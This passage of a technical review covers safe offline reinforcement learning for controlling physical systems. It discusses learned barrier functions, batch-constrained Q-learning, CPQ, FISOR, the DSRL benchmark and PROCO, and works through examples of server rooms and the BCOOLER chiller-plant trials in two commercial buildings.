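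Narava and colleagues also let $\sigma$ depend only on the state, because a version that depended on the action was harder to learn and gave poor estimates from limited samples. The margin therefore can't grow when the policy proposes an action that isn't in the data. In the room whose records all had cooling at 0.5, for example, the temperature rose by exactly 0.5 degree per step, so the fitted noise level, and with it the margin, would be close to zero. The margin would be just as small if the policy turned the cooling off, even though the models that fitted those records predicted anything from 0.5 to 2.0 degrees of warming for that action.

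The team says its data should cover the states well. A million steps of simulated walking may do this, but a plant log from a narrow range of operating conditions usually doesn't.

### A barrier that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe

Another approach keeps the system away from states that the batch doesn't cover. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) train a network $B(x)$ as the barrier function itself, where $x$ is the state. Training pushes $B$ above zero at states labelled safe and below zero at states labelled unsafe. It also pushes $B$ to satisfy the barrier inequality along safe recorded steps.

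The new training term penalizes high values of $B$ at predicted states. To get these states, the program samples random actions from each safe state in the data and predicts where they lead with a dynamics model fitted to the same batch. The penalty gives most weight to the predicted states where $B$ is highest. The other training terms keep $B$ from falling at the recorded safe states, so unfamiliar states end up with lower values. When the controller runs, a filter picks the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy the barrier inequality.

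In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle that it saw only in images from above. The table averages the results for two policies that imitate recorded behaviour, with 50 runs each:

| Filter | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 29% |
| Learned barrier without the penalty | 73% | 11% |
| Barrier trained to avoid unfamiliar states, using safe records only | 97% | 12% |
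| Barrier with the penalty | 90% | 0% |

A true collision rate of up to about 3% could still produce no collisions in 100 runs. When a simple hand-designed controller replaced the imitators, the same filter allowed collisions in 4% of runs, and the agent reached the goal in only 58%.

On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, the penalised barrier reduced the average cost of violations by about 60% and the average reward by about 6% across five policies. The version without the penalty raised the cost from 1.49 with no filter to 2.34, so a filter learned from a batch of data can make a system less safe. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that a larger shift away from the training data may explain this increase on the swimmer.

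Much of the filter's benefit went to policies that were unsafe without it. A policy that imitated only the safe recorded runs of the swimmer had a cost of 0.12 with no filter, compared with the filtered average of 0.59. Its reward was also higher. On a hopping robot, adding the filter to such a policy changed almost nothing. An operator with good records of safe runs may therefore gain more from imitating them than from filtering a riskier policy.

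Tabbara and Sibai state that their method offers no formal guarantee. It also needs examples of unsafe states, which a well-run plant rarely records. The barrier in the table that used only safe records does not need them, but it was sensitive to its settings and failed badly on a simpler version of the navigation task. Both the penalty and the filter depend on the fitted dynamics. If the model wrongly predicts that cooling has no effect, every sampled action leads to the same predicted state, and the filter cannot distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones.

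Some earlier methods prove that a barrier learned from data is valid. Tabbara and Sibai explain that these proofs need records throughout the region where the system will operate, and a limit on how quickly the functions can change between records. Suppose the difference between the two sides of the barrier inequality changes by at most 0.5 per degree. If every state lies within 0.1 degree of a record, a margin of 0.05 at each record guarantees that the inequality holds between records. If the log ends at 25 °C, a state at 27 °C is two degrees from the nearest record, so the margin would have to be 1.0. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later method, V-OCBF, that also learns the barrier and the dynamics from a batch, so it too depends on what the batch covers.

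### The price of caution

The argument for accepting cautious behaviour is that, as Schäfer and colleagues point out, exceeding a mechanical limit can cause irreversible damage, whereas a cautious controller usually loses only some speed or energy. Also, when the data do not show what an action will do, the operator has no sound basis for letting the filter approve it.

Critics object that these losses can make a learned controller pointless. Bouvier and colleagues write that robust control, which plans for the worst case, tends to be overly conservative in practice. In Tabbara and Sibai's tests, the diffusion-based method of Zheng and colleagues almost never exceeded the swimmer's speed limit but earned a normalised reward of −0.08. A plant owner who saw that result would probably keep the old controller. The policy that imitated safe runs earned 0.45 with the penalised barrier and exceeded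 the limit about as rarely.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a case study on drone flight, lets the designer replace an unsafe action with one that is either provably safe or only well behaved in practice. The second kind of replacement may recover performance, but the proof no longer covers it.

A wide margin is a reasonable start for most equipment, because an operator can narrow it later but can't undo a broken joint. The safest way to narrow it is to improve the model. If the operator can collect new data, each round of cautious running can reduce the model's uncertainty and enlarge the range of permitted actions. With a fixed batch of data, the operator can narrow the margin only by using physical knowledge or accepting more risk.

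## Learning state limits from a fixed batch in simulation

Tabbara and Sibai learned a barrier from a batch and used it to correct policies that they had trained separately. A learner can also take the state limit into account during training, so that one batch yields a policy that earns reward and stays within the limit. Researchers have tested this mostly in simulators, where violations do no damage and are easy to count.

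Such a learner works under two constraints that are easy to confuse. The safety constraint keeps the system's state within a limit, such as a maximum temperature of 27 °C. The batch constraint restricts the policy to actions that the records cover, because the learner can't reliably estimate what other actions would do.

### Close to the batch but over the limit

Suppose the log of the hand-worked room shows that the old controller always set cooling to 0.5 in busy hours. The room is now at 26.8 °C and the load is 1.4. A policy that imitates the log sets cooling to 0.5 again, and the room reaches $26.8 + 1.4 - 1.0 = 27.2$ °C, which is unsafe. Full cooling would safely bring the room down to 26.2 °C, but the log contains no example of it.

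Staying close to the batch keeps the learner's estimates accurate but doesn't ensure that the room stays within its temperature limit. The learner needs accurate estimates to respect that limit, so most methods constrain both the temperature and the distance from the batch.

Matching the batch can conflict with staying within the cost limit. Suppose half the recorded runs have a total cost of 0, the other half have a cost of 40, and the limit is 10. A policy that matches the whole batch will have an average cost of about 20. The designer could discard the unsafe runs, but Xu and colleagues point out that this also discards high-reward steps. A good policy might combine some of those steps with steps from safe runs and still stay within the limit.

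### Extrapolation error and batch-constrained Q-learning

Extrapolation error, the misjudged value of an action outside the batch, also spreads to actions inside it. Q-learning, the standard way to estimate a value function, repeatedly moves the value of each recorded step towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $s'$ is the recorded next state. The maximum covers every possible action in $s'$, whether or not anyone has tried it there.

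Suppose the reward is minus the cooling used. At $s'$, the log contains cooling levels of 0.5 and 0.6, with values of −5 and −6. A network that extends this line gives zero cooling a value of 0, although switching off would overheat the room. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the step before, which used cooling of 0.5, is $-0.5 + 0 = -0.5$. Using only recorded actions, it would be $-0.5 - 4.95 = -5.45$. This makes the value of a recorded action wrong as well, and later updates spread the error to earlier steps.

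Fujimoto and colleagues identify two other sources of the error. If outcomes are partly random, a few records of an action may misrepresent what usually follows. Because training samples records uniformly, the network fits common situations best, even if the new policy would mostly lead to rare ones.

They showed how serious this can be by training two agents at once with the same algorithm and the same data. One agent chose the actions for a simulated hopping robot, and the other only learned from the resulting records. The second agent did much worse in every trial. Expert data didn't help. An agent trained on a million steps from an expert soon switched to actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

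Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, restricts the maximum to recorded pairs of state and action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the batch. For a deterministic system with finitely many states, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a policy's value estimate is exact for every possible reward if and only if the policy uses only recorded pairs. They also prove that the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. This requires every recorded next state to appear as the start of another record, unless the run ended there.

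The guarantee concerns reward, so a temperature limit matters only if the reward includes it. The exact rule also fails with real sensors, which almost never give the same set of readings twice. The version for continuous states and actions, BCQ, replaces exact matches with similar ones:

1. A generative model learns which actions the behaviour policy tends to take in each state.
2. In a given state, the program samples $n$ actions from this model.
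3. A second network adjusts each sample by at most $\Phi$ to increase its estimated value.
4. Two value networks score the adjusted actions, and the policy takes the best one. The training target gives more weight to the lower of the two scores, which penalises actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

The policy imitates the batch when $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, and approaches ordinary Q-learning with many samples and a large $\Phi$. If a room's log shows cooling between 0.5 and 0.6 in busy hours, $\Phi = 0.05$ would allow roughly 0.45 to 0.65. The result resembles a separate action bound for each state, derived from the data, except that the generative model may occasionally produce an action outside it.

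In tests on simulated robots, BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy on every task. One batch came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, and BCQ clearly outperformed that expert. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result for several Atari games, using data collected by a single policy. Algorithms that ignored the batch's coverage did poorly when the data had little variety, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

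### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues combined the two constraints in Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ). It learns one value function, $Q_r$, for reward and another, $Q_c$, for cost, with a soft limit $l$ on the expected total cost. CPQ assigns a high estimated cost to actions outside the batch, so a single test against $l$ excludes both dangerous and unfamiliar actions.

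The method first fits the cost estimate by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[(Q_c - \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c)^2\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

The first term fits $Q_c$ to the recorded costs. It uses the usual target, $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q_c$, which is the current cost plus the discounted cost estimate for the next step. The second term raises $Q_c$ for actions from $\nu$, the policy's proposed actions that look unfamiliar. To find them, the program uses a generative model trained on the batch to compress each proposed action into a short code, then flags actions whose codes differ too much from the expected ones. The weight $\alpha$ adjusts automatically and stops growing once the flagged actions have an average estimated cost above $1.5\,l$.

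The reward estimate then counts future reward only from actions that pass the test:

$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{1}\big(Q_c(s',a') \le l\big)\,Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Finally, the policy maximises $\mathbb{1}(Q_c \le l)\,Q_r$.

An action that fails the test therefore gets a value of zero. Zero is a penalty only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If the reward were minus the energy used, zero would be the best possible value, so a designer would first have to add a constant to make all rewards positive.

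At 26.8 °C in the example above, CPQ would give full cooling a high cost because that action is unfamiliar. If the recorded setting of 0.5 also fails the test, every action has a value of zero, and the policy cannot rank them when the choice of action matters most. Zheng and colleagues also criticise CPQ for distorting the value function, which may then generalise poorly.

### Estimating the largest feasible region

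FISOR, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, separates states that can still stay within the limit from states that can't. Let $h(s)$ measure how far a state exceeds the limit, such as $T - 27$ in the room. The feasible value is the lowest peak of $h$ that any policy can achieve from that state:

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The largest feasible region is the set of states where $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. In the room example worked by hand, with a rate limit, peak load and a last command of 0.3, the temperature rises another 1.6 degrees even with the fastest response. The feasible value is therefore $26.6 - 27 = -0.4$ at 25 °C and $+0.6$ at 26 °C.

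Unlike a cost limit of zero, this test tolerates small errors in the estimate. The feasible value is well below zero in most safe states, so such errors matter only near the boundary.

The learner estimates the value from the batch by fitting

$$Q_h(s,a) \approx (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}.$$

The peak from now on is either the current value or a later one, so the formula takes the larger of the two. The discount factor, close to 1, makes the repeated updates converge.

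$V_h(s)$ should be the lowest $Q_h$ among the available actions, but a search over all actions would include some that aren't in the batch. FISOR therefore fits $V_h$ to the recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error, which gives values of $Q_h$ below the fit nine times the weight of values above it. If half the records in a state have $Q_h = -0.4$ and half have $0.6$, the fitted value is $-0.3$, compared with an ordinary average of $0.1$. But if only one record in a hundred has the safer action, the fitted value is about $0.52$ and FISOR classifies the state as infeasible.

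The "largest" region is therefore the largest that the recorded actions seem to allow. The fit also averages over recorded next states, so when the heat load is random, $Q_h$ estimates an average peak, whereas the filters for the hand-worked room used the worst peak.

The policy then imitates the batch, but with each recorded action weighted by

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\big(\alpha_1 A_r^*(s,a)\big)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big(Q_h^*(s,a) \le 0\big) & \text{if } V_h^*(s) \le 0,\\[2pt] \exp\big(-\alpha_2 A_h^*(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h^*(s) > 0. \end{cases}$$

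Here $A = Q - V$ is an action's advantage, its value minus the state's value, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how strongly the weights favour better actions. In a feasible state, the policy favours high-reward actions among those that keep the state feasible. In an infeasible state, it ignores reward and reduces the coming violation, which CPQ cannot do. A diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, learns the weighted distribution. At run time, the program draws 16 actions from the model and carries out the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

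The rule for infeasible states made a large difference in tests. On one task with a simulated car, removing it raised the cost from 0.58 to 6.53 times the limit.

### The DSRL benchmark and its definition of safe

Most of these methods use the same test data, called DSRL, from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators. SafetyGymnasium has 21, in which robots move among hazards or run under a speed limit, BulletSafetyGym has eight similar but shorter tasks, and MetaDrive has nine driving tasks. The batches contain about 75,000 recorded runs.

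To produce the batches, Liu and colleagues trained safe-learning algorithms online under many different cost limits and pooled the runs. They then thinned runs with similar reward and cost, so that the data range from cautious to reckless behaviour. They also supply filters that make the data harder to learn from, for example by removing runs within a chosen range of reward and cost. Without these filters, the batches are much more varied than a log from a well-run plant and contain many violations.

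The benchmark measures safety by the normalised cost,

$$C_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{C_\pi + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon},$$

where $C_\pi$ is the policy's average total cost per run, $\kappa$ is the limit, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Liu and colleagues write that an agent must not violate any safety constraint, but a normalised cost below 1 only means that average violations stayed within a budget.

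FISOR aims for zero violations, but Zheng and colleagues also counted a policy as safe if its normalised cost was below 1. They set the cost limit at 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere, which is stricter than usual for the benchmark. Brahmanage and Kumar tested newer methods at three cost limits per task. The table counts the tasks on which each method's average cost stayed within the limit.

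| Method | Approach | Zheng and colleagues, 26 tasks | Brahmanage and Kumar, 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copies the recorded actions | 0 | – |
| BCQ-Lag | BCQ with an adjustable penalty for cost | 0 | – |
| COptiDICE | Reweights the records | 2 | – |
| TREBI | Generates safe runs with a diffusion model | 5 | – |
| CDT | Predicts actions with a transformer | 8 | 21 |
| CPQ | Treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 13 | – |
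| FISOR | Estimates the feasible region | 26 | – |
| LSPC (2025) | Limits a policy built on a generative model | – | 20 |
| CCAC (2025) | Gives the policy the budget as an input | – | 22 |
| CAPS (2025) | Switches between policies | – | 34 |
| BCRL (2026) | Tracks a remaining budget | – | 38 |

The columns aren't comparable because the tasks and limits differ. In both columns, the method with the perfect score is the one the paper proposes, and its developers also ran the competing methods.

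Some methods stayed within the limit by making almost no progress on the task. CPQ's normalised reward was zero or negative on 12 of the 13 tasks where it was safe. FISOR earned more on most tasks, with averages of 0.30 to 0.39 in the three simulators, but scored −0.04 on the swimming robot.

Few of the policies avoided violations completely. FISOR's average cost rounded to 0.00 on seven of the 26 tasks. On another, in which a car pushes an object, its normalised cost was 0.89, or about 8.9 per run. BCRL's averages also combine very different results. On one button-pressing task, its normalised cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. Because costs can't be negative, a standard deviation that large means that at least one of the averaged results was more than five times the budget.

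### Hard limits or a cost budget

Zheng and colleagues argue that a limit on average cost is unacceptable in safety-critical industry, and that the right limit is hard to choose. In their tests of methods with soft constraints, tightening the limit sometimes increased the final cost.

Brahmanage and Kumar defend budgets by arguing that real tasks have to balance reward against safety. Their main example is a simulation of ship navigation, based on two years of vessel tracks from the crowded Singapore Strait. Each close encounter, in which another vessel comes within 555 metres, counts against the budget. Even the experienced captains in the records had an encounter rate of 30% in the busiest scenarios, so a complete ban on close encounters might leave a ship with no permitted course.

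Their method, budget-conditioned reachability, replaces the fixed feasible region with one that depends on the remaining budget $\delta$. An action is permitted if the lowest expected future cost after taking it, $Q_C^*(s,a)$, is no more than $\delta$. In a deterministic system, the program subtracts each cost from the budget and corrects for discounting:

$$\delta' = \frac{\delta - c(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

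With a large budget almost every action is permitted, and as the budget runs out only careful ones remain.

Subtraction isn't enough when outcomes are random, because bad luck can lead to a state where even the best policy would exceed the remaining budget. The method then uses

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected future cost from the new state. Suppose the budget is 2 and discounting is negligible. An action costs nothing now, but has a 10% chance of leading to a state with an unavoidable cost of 10, so $Q_C^* = 1$. If all goes well, the new budget is $0 + 1 = 1$. If not, it is $10 + 1 = 11$. The average is still 2, but the budget of the unlucky run has risen to more than five times its starting value.

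Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy that takes only permitted actions keeps the expected total cost within the original budget. The proof covers the average over runs, so a single run may still exceed the budget. It also assumes exact cost values, whereas the learner estimates them from the batch. They don't check each action once the policy is in use. Instead, the learner trains on records paired with budgets large enough for the recorded action, and they found that the resulting policy stayed within its budget without any further penalty.

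In the shipping simulation, the learned policy had an encounter rate of 26% and reached its destination in 88% of runs. CCAC had an encounter rate of only 11% but never reached the destination. The other ships replayed their historical tracks and didn't react to the controlled ship, so the test is weak evidence of how real traffic would respond.

A budget suits harm that builds up gradually, such as wear from repeated hours slightly above the recommended temperature. A hard limit is the right goal for equipment like a robot arm that breaks the first time it hits a mechanical stop, because safe runs don't make up for the damage. However, the results for FISOR show that training towards a hard limit doesn't ensure zero violations. Both kinds of method also have to estimate future violations from the batch.

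### A batch with no violations

A well-run plant may have no violations on record. Two rooms that produce exactly the same log show why this is a problem. Both have a constant load of 1, and a cooling setting $a$ of 0.4 or more lowers the temperature by $2a$ per step. Below 0.4, cooling in room A is still $2a$, but in room B the fan stalls and removes no heat. The old controller always kept the cooling setting between 0.4 and 0.7 and the temperature below 26.5 °C.

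Any learner that receives this log must produce the same policy for both rooms, or the same mix of policies if its training involves chance. Suppose the policy saves energy by setting cooling to 0.3 at 26.4 °C. Room A warms to 26.8 °C and stays within its limit, while room B reaches 27.4 °C and exceeds its limit. A policy that never sets cooling below 0.4 avoids this but wastes energy in room A.

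Any policy that takes an action the batch doesn't record for the current state could break the limit at that step, because a system that does so can still match every record. Guaranteeing that the limit holds therefore requires either a policy that stays within the batch or an assumption about what happens outside it, such as a minimum cooling effect.

The theorem by Fujimoto and colleagues assumes that the system is deterministic and that the recorded steps connect into complete runs. Under those conditions, if no recorded step breaks the limit, a policy that uses only exact recorded state-action pairs can't break it either. Real controllers meet states that are similar to the recorded ones but not identical, so the designer still has to assume that the system responds similarly in similar states.

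Incomplete runs are also a problem. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that an operator stops whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe, but the robot's momentum would have caused a collision if the operator had not stopped it. A plant log can have the same gap if a fallback controller takes over near the limit and the learner's data omit what that controller did.

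If the records are labeled only as safe or unsafe, every record in a violation-free batch is labeled safe. FISOR's feasible value is then below zero in every state, so the method treats the whole system as feasible and optimizes the policy only for reward.

### Adding a description of the limit and a learned model

Xue and colleagues fill the gap with a written description of the constraint and a model of the system. Their method, PROCO, works in four steps:

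1. A large language model receives a description of the state variables and the safety rule, and writes a cost function that also marks states near the limit as unsafe.
2. The program checks this function against the records. It must flag every known unsafe example and a moderate share of the safe records. If it fails, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
3. Several networks learn the system's dynamics from the batch. Starting from recorded states, the program simulates short runs with some random variation in the actions, and keeps only those that end in a violation.
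4. An existing method such as FISOR learns the feasible value from the real and simulated steps together. For simulated steps it uses the worst next state that any of the networks predicts. The reward estimate and the policy still learn only from real records.

The stricter cost function compensates for model errors, which accumulate with each simulated step. If a room warms by 0.1 °C per step from 26 °C, it reaches the 27 °C limit after ten steps. If the cost function treats 26.5 °C as unsafe, the simulation reaches an unsafe state after five steps, when its predictions are more reliable.

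Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks. They removed the unsafe data from the batches but kept states from which a violation was already unavoidable. "Safe" again meant staying within a budget, an average of at most ten unsafe steps per run.

| Method | Safe tasks, of 17 | Average normalised cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 4.44 | 0.36 |
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
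| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

FISOR met its limit on all 26 tasks when the data included violations, but failed on all 17 tasks when it didn't. Imitation also failed on all 17, averaging about 44 unsafe steps per run, even though it had seen only safe examples. It might do better on an ordinary plant log, because these batches still contain the steps leading up to each violation.

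PROCO reduced the average cost by 79% to 94%, depending on the method. The safety improvements of over 400% that Xue and colleagues claim are drops in normalised cost multiplied by 100, not relative changes. Rewards also fell by half or more, though the original policies had earned their rewards partly by violating the limit. The average cost of FISOR with PROCO rounded to zero on only two tasks.

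Xue and colleagues still kept 100 unsafe examples per task to check the cost function, and safety was poor when they skipped this check. Policies were also less safe when the language model was DeepSeek R1 rather than o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they restored all the unsafe data, adding PROCO to FISOR became a trade-off between lower cost and higher reward.

A server room hardly needs the language model, because the operator already knows that the limit is 27 °C and a thermometer measures the distance to it. The operator does not reliably know how the room behaves outside the log, and PROCO's model of that behaviour comes from the same log. One of PROCO's proofs assumes that the networks' predictions always include the true next state, but in room B all of the predictions could miss the effect of the stalled fan.

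The benchmark batches came from many policies that took different levels of risk, which gave the networks varied actions to learn from. Xue and colleagues found that even with these data, longer simulated runs made the navigation policies less safe, because the navigation dynamics were harder to learn. A log from one cautious controller would give the model much less varied data.

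## Two commercial buildings: 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials in which DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, to control the cooling of two commercial buildings. At first, they had only a log from one cautious controller. Their controller, BCOOLER, was based on the system that cools Google's own data centres and worked under 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings.

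### Google's safeguards in 2018

The first version, the subject of Evans and Gao's *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016), only made recommendations. Operators checked each one and carried it out by hand, which they found too much work. By 2018 a successor controlled the cooling in several data centres directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the results of different combinations of actions, and sent the best permitted combination to the plant. DeepMind listed eight safeguards:

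| Safeguard | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Rejects actions whose effects the program cannot predict confidently |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against the operators' limits, then against the local control system's own limits |
| Continuous monitoring | Detects broken limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state after a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
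| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program and the plant in contact |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when AI control ends |
| Human override | Gives operators' commands priority at all times |

Only uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification check a command before it reaches the equipment. The others mostly detect problems or return the plant to conventional control.

Google's patent application *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022), first filed in 2017, gives possible details of the local check. The plant's controller can test whether each setting and its rate of change are within acceptable ranges, whether recent settings have varied too much, and whether any sensor reads outside its normal range. If a check fails, or no message arrives for longer than a set time, a rule-based controller can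 take over. None of these tests needs a learned model, so they still work when the networks are wrong.

DeepMind also deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which meant giving up some energy savings. It reported average savings of about 30% relative to historical performance, up from 12% at launch. Over that period the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not classify this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source, but the safeguards would work the same way for any learned controller.

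### How BCOOLER chose an action

A chiller plant makes cold water for a building's air conditioning. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move heat from this water into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. A rule-based program called the sequence of operations normally selects which machines run and gives each one a setpoint.

BCOOLER made these decisions every five minutes, with the aim of using as little energy as possible. Each action consisted of 12 settings. At one site they included a water temperature for each chiller, from 40 to 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), the number of pumps, and a flow of 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute through the second loop. One decision took four steps:

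1. **Generate candidates.** Seven of the settings are continuous and five are whole numbers. With only four values for each continuous setting, there are $4^7 \times 4^2 \times 3^3$, or about 7 million, combinations. The program applies the action limits to one setting at a time as it builds the combinations, which leaves about 100,000. If more remain, it keeps a random selection of about that size.
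2. **Predict the results.** Ten networks with the same design but different starting weights each predict the average power use over the next 15 minutes. For every reading with an upper limit they also predict the highest value in that period, and for every reading with a lower limit the lowest value.
3. **Discard risky candidates.** The program adds a margin for disagreement between the networks and removes any candidate that would then break a limit.
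4. **Choose.** In 95% of decisions the program takes the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted power, after adding a penalty for disagreement. In the other 5% it explores, which means that it picks at random but favours candidates that might turn out to use little power.

For a reading with an upper limit $u$, the filter in step 3 keeps the set

$$A_{\text{safe}} = \{a \in A : \mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u\}.$$

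Here $A$ is the set of candidates, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten predictions. The trials used $\alpha = 1$. For a lower limit, the program has to subtract the margin instead. A candidate must pass the test for all 24 readings.

Suppose that the supply water may not exceed 45 °F and the networks give these predictions for four candidates:

| Candidate | Highest water temperature (°F) | With margin (°F) | Predicted power (kW) |
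|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.2 | 44.4 | 510 ± 5 |
| B | 44.7 ± 0.2 | 44.9 | 495 ± 10 |
| C | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 45.3 | 480 ± 10 |
| D | 44.5 ± 0.2 | 44.7 | 500 ± 40 |

The filter discards C, although its mean prediction is below the limit. In an ordinary decision, the program adds the disagreement to the predicted power and chooses B, at 505 kW. When it explores, it subtracts the disagreement, which makes D the best option, at 460 kW. With the weighting that Luo and colleagues used, applied to power in kilowatts, it would pick A, B and D with probabilities of about 26%, 32% and 41%. Exploratory actions go through the same filter, so the program never deliberately breaks a limit to explore.

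The margin is fairly thin. If the errors were normally distributed and the networks' disagreement matched the errors' true spread, a candidate at the threshold would still break the limit about 16% of the time. The disagreement also doesn't account for random events that none of the networks can predict, such as a sudden rise in load. By contrast, the margin in Narava and colleagues' filter for walking robots covered random variation but not disagreement.

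The predictions also cover only the next 15 minutes, and they assume that the controller will keep acting as it did in the records. Fifteen minutes is too short for deciding how many chillers to run, because a chiller is not allowed to switch on and off more than once in two hours. Before switching one off, the controller needs a prediction of whether the others can carry the load for that long. Luo and colleagues used a hand-written rule for this decision and the search for the other settings. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem with separate policies for slow and fast decisions.

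### Why only the action limits had a guarantee

The facility managers needed a guarantee that BCOOLER would never break an action limit. This was possible because BCOOLER checked its proposed actions and never sent a combination that broke a limit. The building management system ran further safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the equipment.

The limits on sensor readings were less strict than those on actions, and the managers accepted small violations. Luo and colleagues thought a hard constraint on future readings was impossible to guarantee, because actions have lasting effects and the weather is partly random. They considered penalizing each violation, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. They settled on a filter that keeps the readings within their limits if the networks' predictions are correct.

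Limiting a controller's actions does not by itself keep a building at a safe temperature, though some designers claim it does. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a trial in a house where a fixed layer blocked any thermostat setpoint below 17 °C. The house could still have become colder than that if the heating had been too weak for the weather, but the paper says the layer ensured that the house never fell to an unsafe temperature, whatever the policy did.

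Some of the limits were more complicated than a fixed number. One temperature limit nested several minimums and maximums of sensor measurements and of values that the managers had chosen and might change. With invented values, and assuming that one of the measurements is the outdoor temperature $T_{\text{out}}$, a limit of this kind in °F would be

$$T \le \min\big(52,\ 3 + \max(44,\ \min(50,\ 50 - 0.3\,(T_{\text{out}} - 60)))\big).$$

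When it is 60 °F outside, the limit is 52 °F. It falls to 50 °F when the outdoor temperature reaches 70 °F, and to 47 °F at 80 °F. A limit like this changes during the day, and an error in the outdoor sensor would set it to the wrong value.

A policy network would have had to learn to satisfy all these rules together. Luo and colleagues thought this would take careful tuning of the reward, which is one reason they searched a list of candidates instead.

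### Three months in each building

The first trial took place at a university, where the plant cools several campus buildings. The second was in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted about three months, in the season between warm and cool weather.

BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that both had similar weather and loads. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each switch, because the plant still showed the effects of the previous controller. It then grouped hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group.

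BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the conventional controllers on the campus and about 13% less in the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned those controllers before the trials, so the savings over an average plant might be larger. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high loads, when the machines run near full capacity, leaving it few choices. A long, hot summer could therefore lower the average savings.

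In one trial the savings grew over time. Luo and colleagues suggest that more training data, software fixes or the cooler autumn weather may have caused this, but they could not separate the effects.

The trials are well designed compared with most of the field. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling trials and judged that 71% used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. They recommend a measured baseline in the same building and at least a week of testing, ideally a month or more. Both BCOOLER trials meet those standards. However, the trials cover only two sites, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes them as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

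The evidence on the limits on sensor readings is less precise. Luo and colleagues plot how often BCOOLER met each limit in one of the trials and conclude that it did so "most of the time", at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's. Their introduction makes a stronger claim, that the system saved energy "while satisfying system constraints".

Matching the old controller is a reasonable standard for comfort, since occupants already lived with its performance. But a violation rate doesn't show how large the violations were, and an average over months can hide one long violation. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, so a recorded violation didn't always mean something was wrong.

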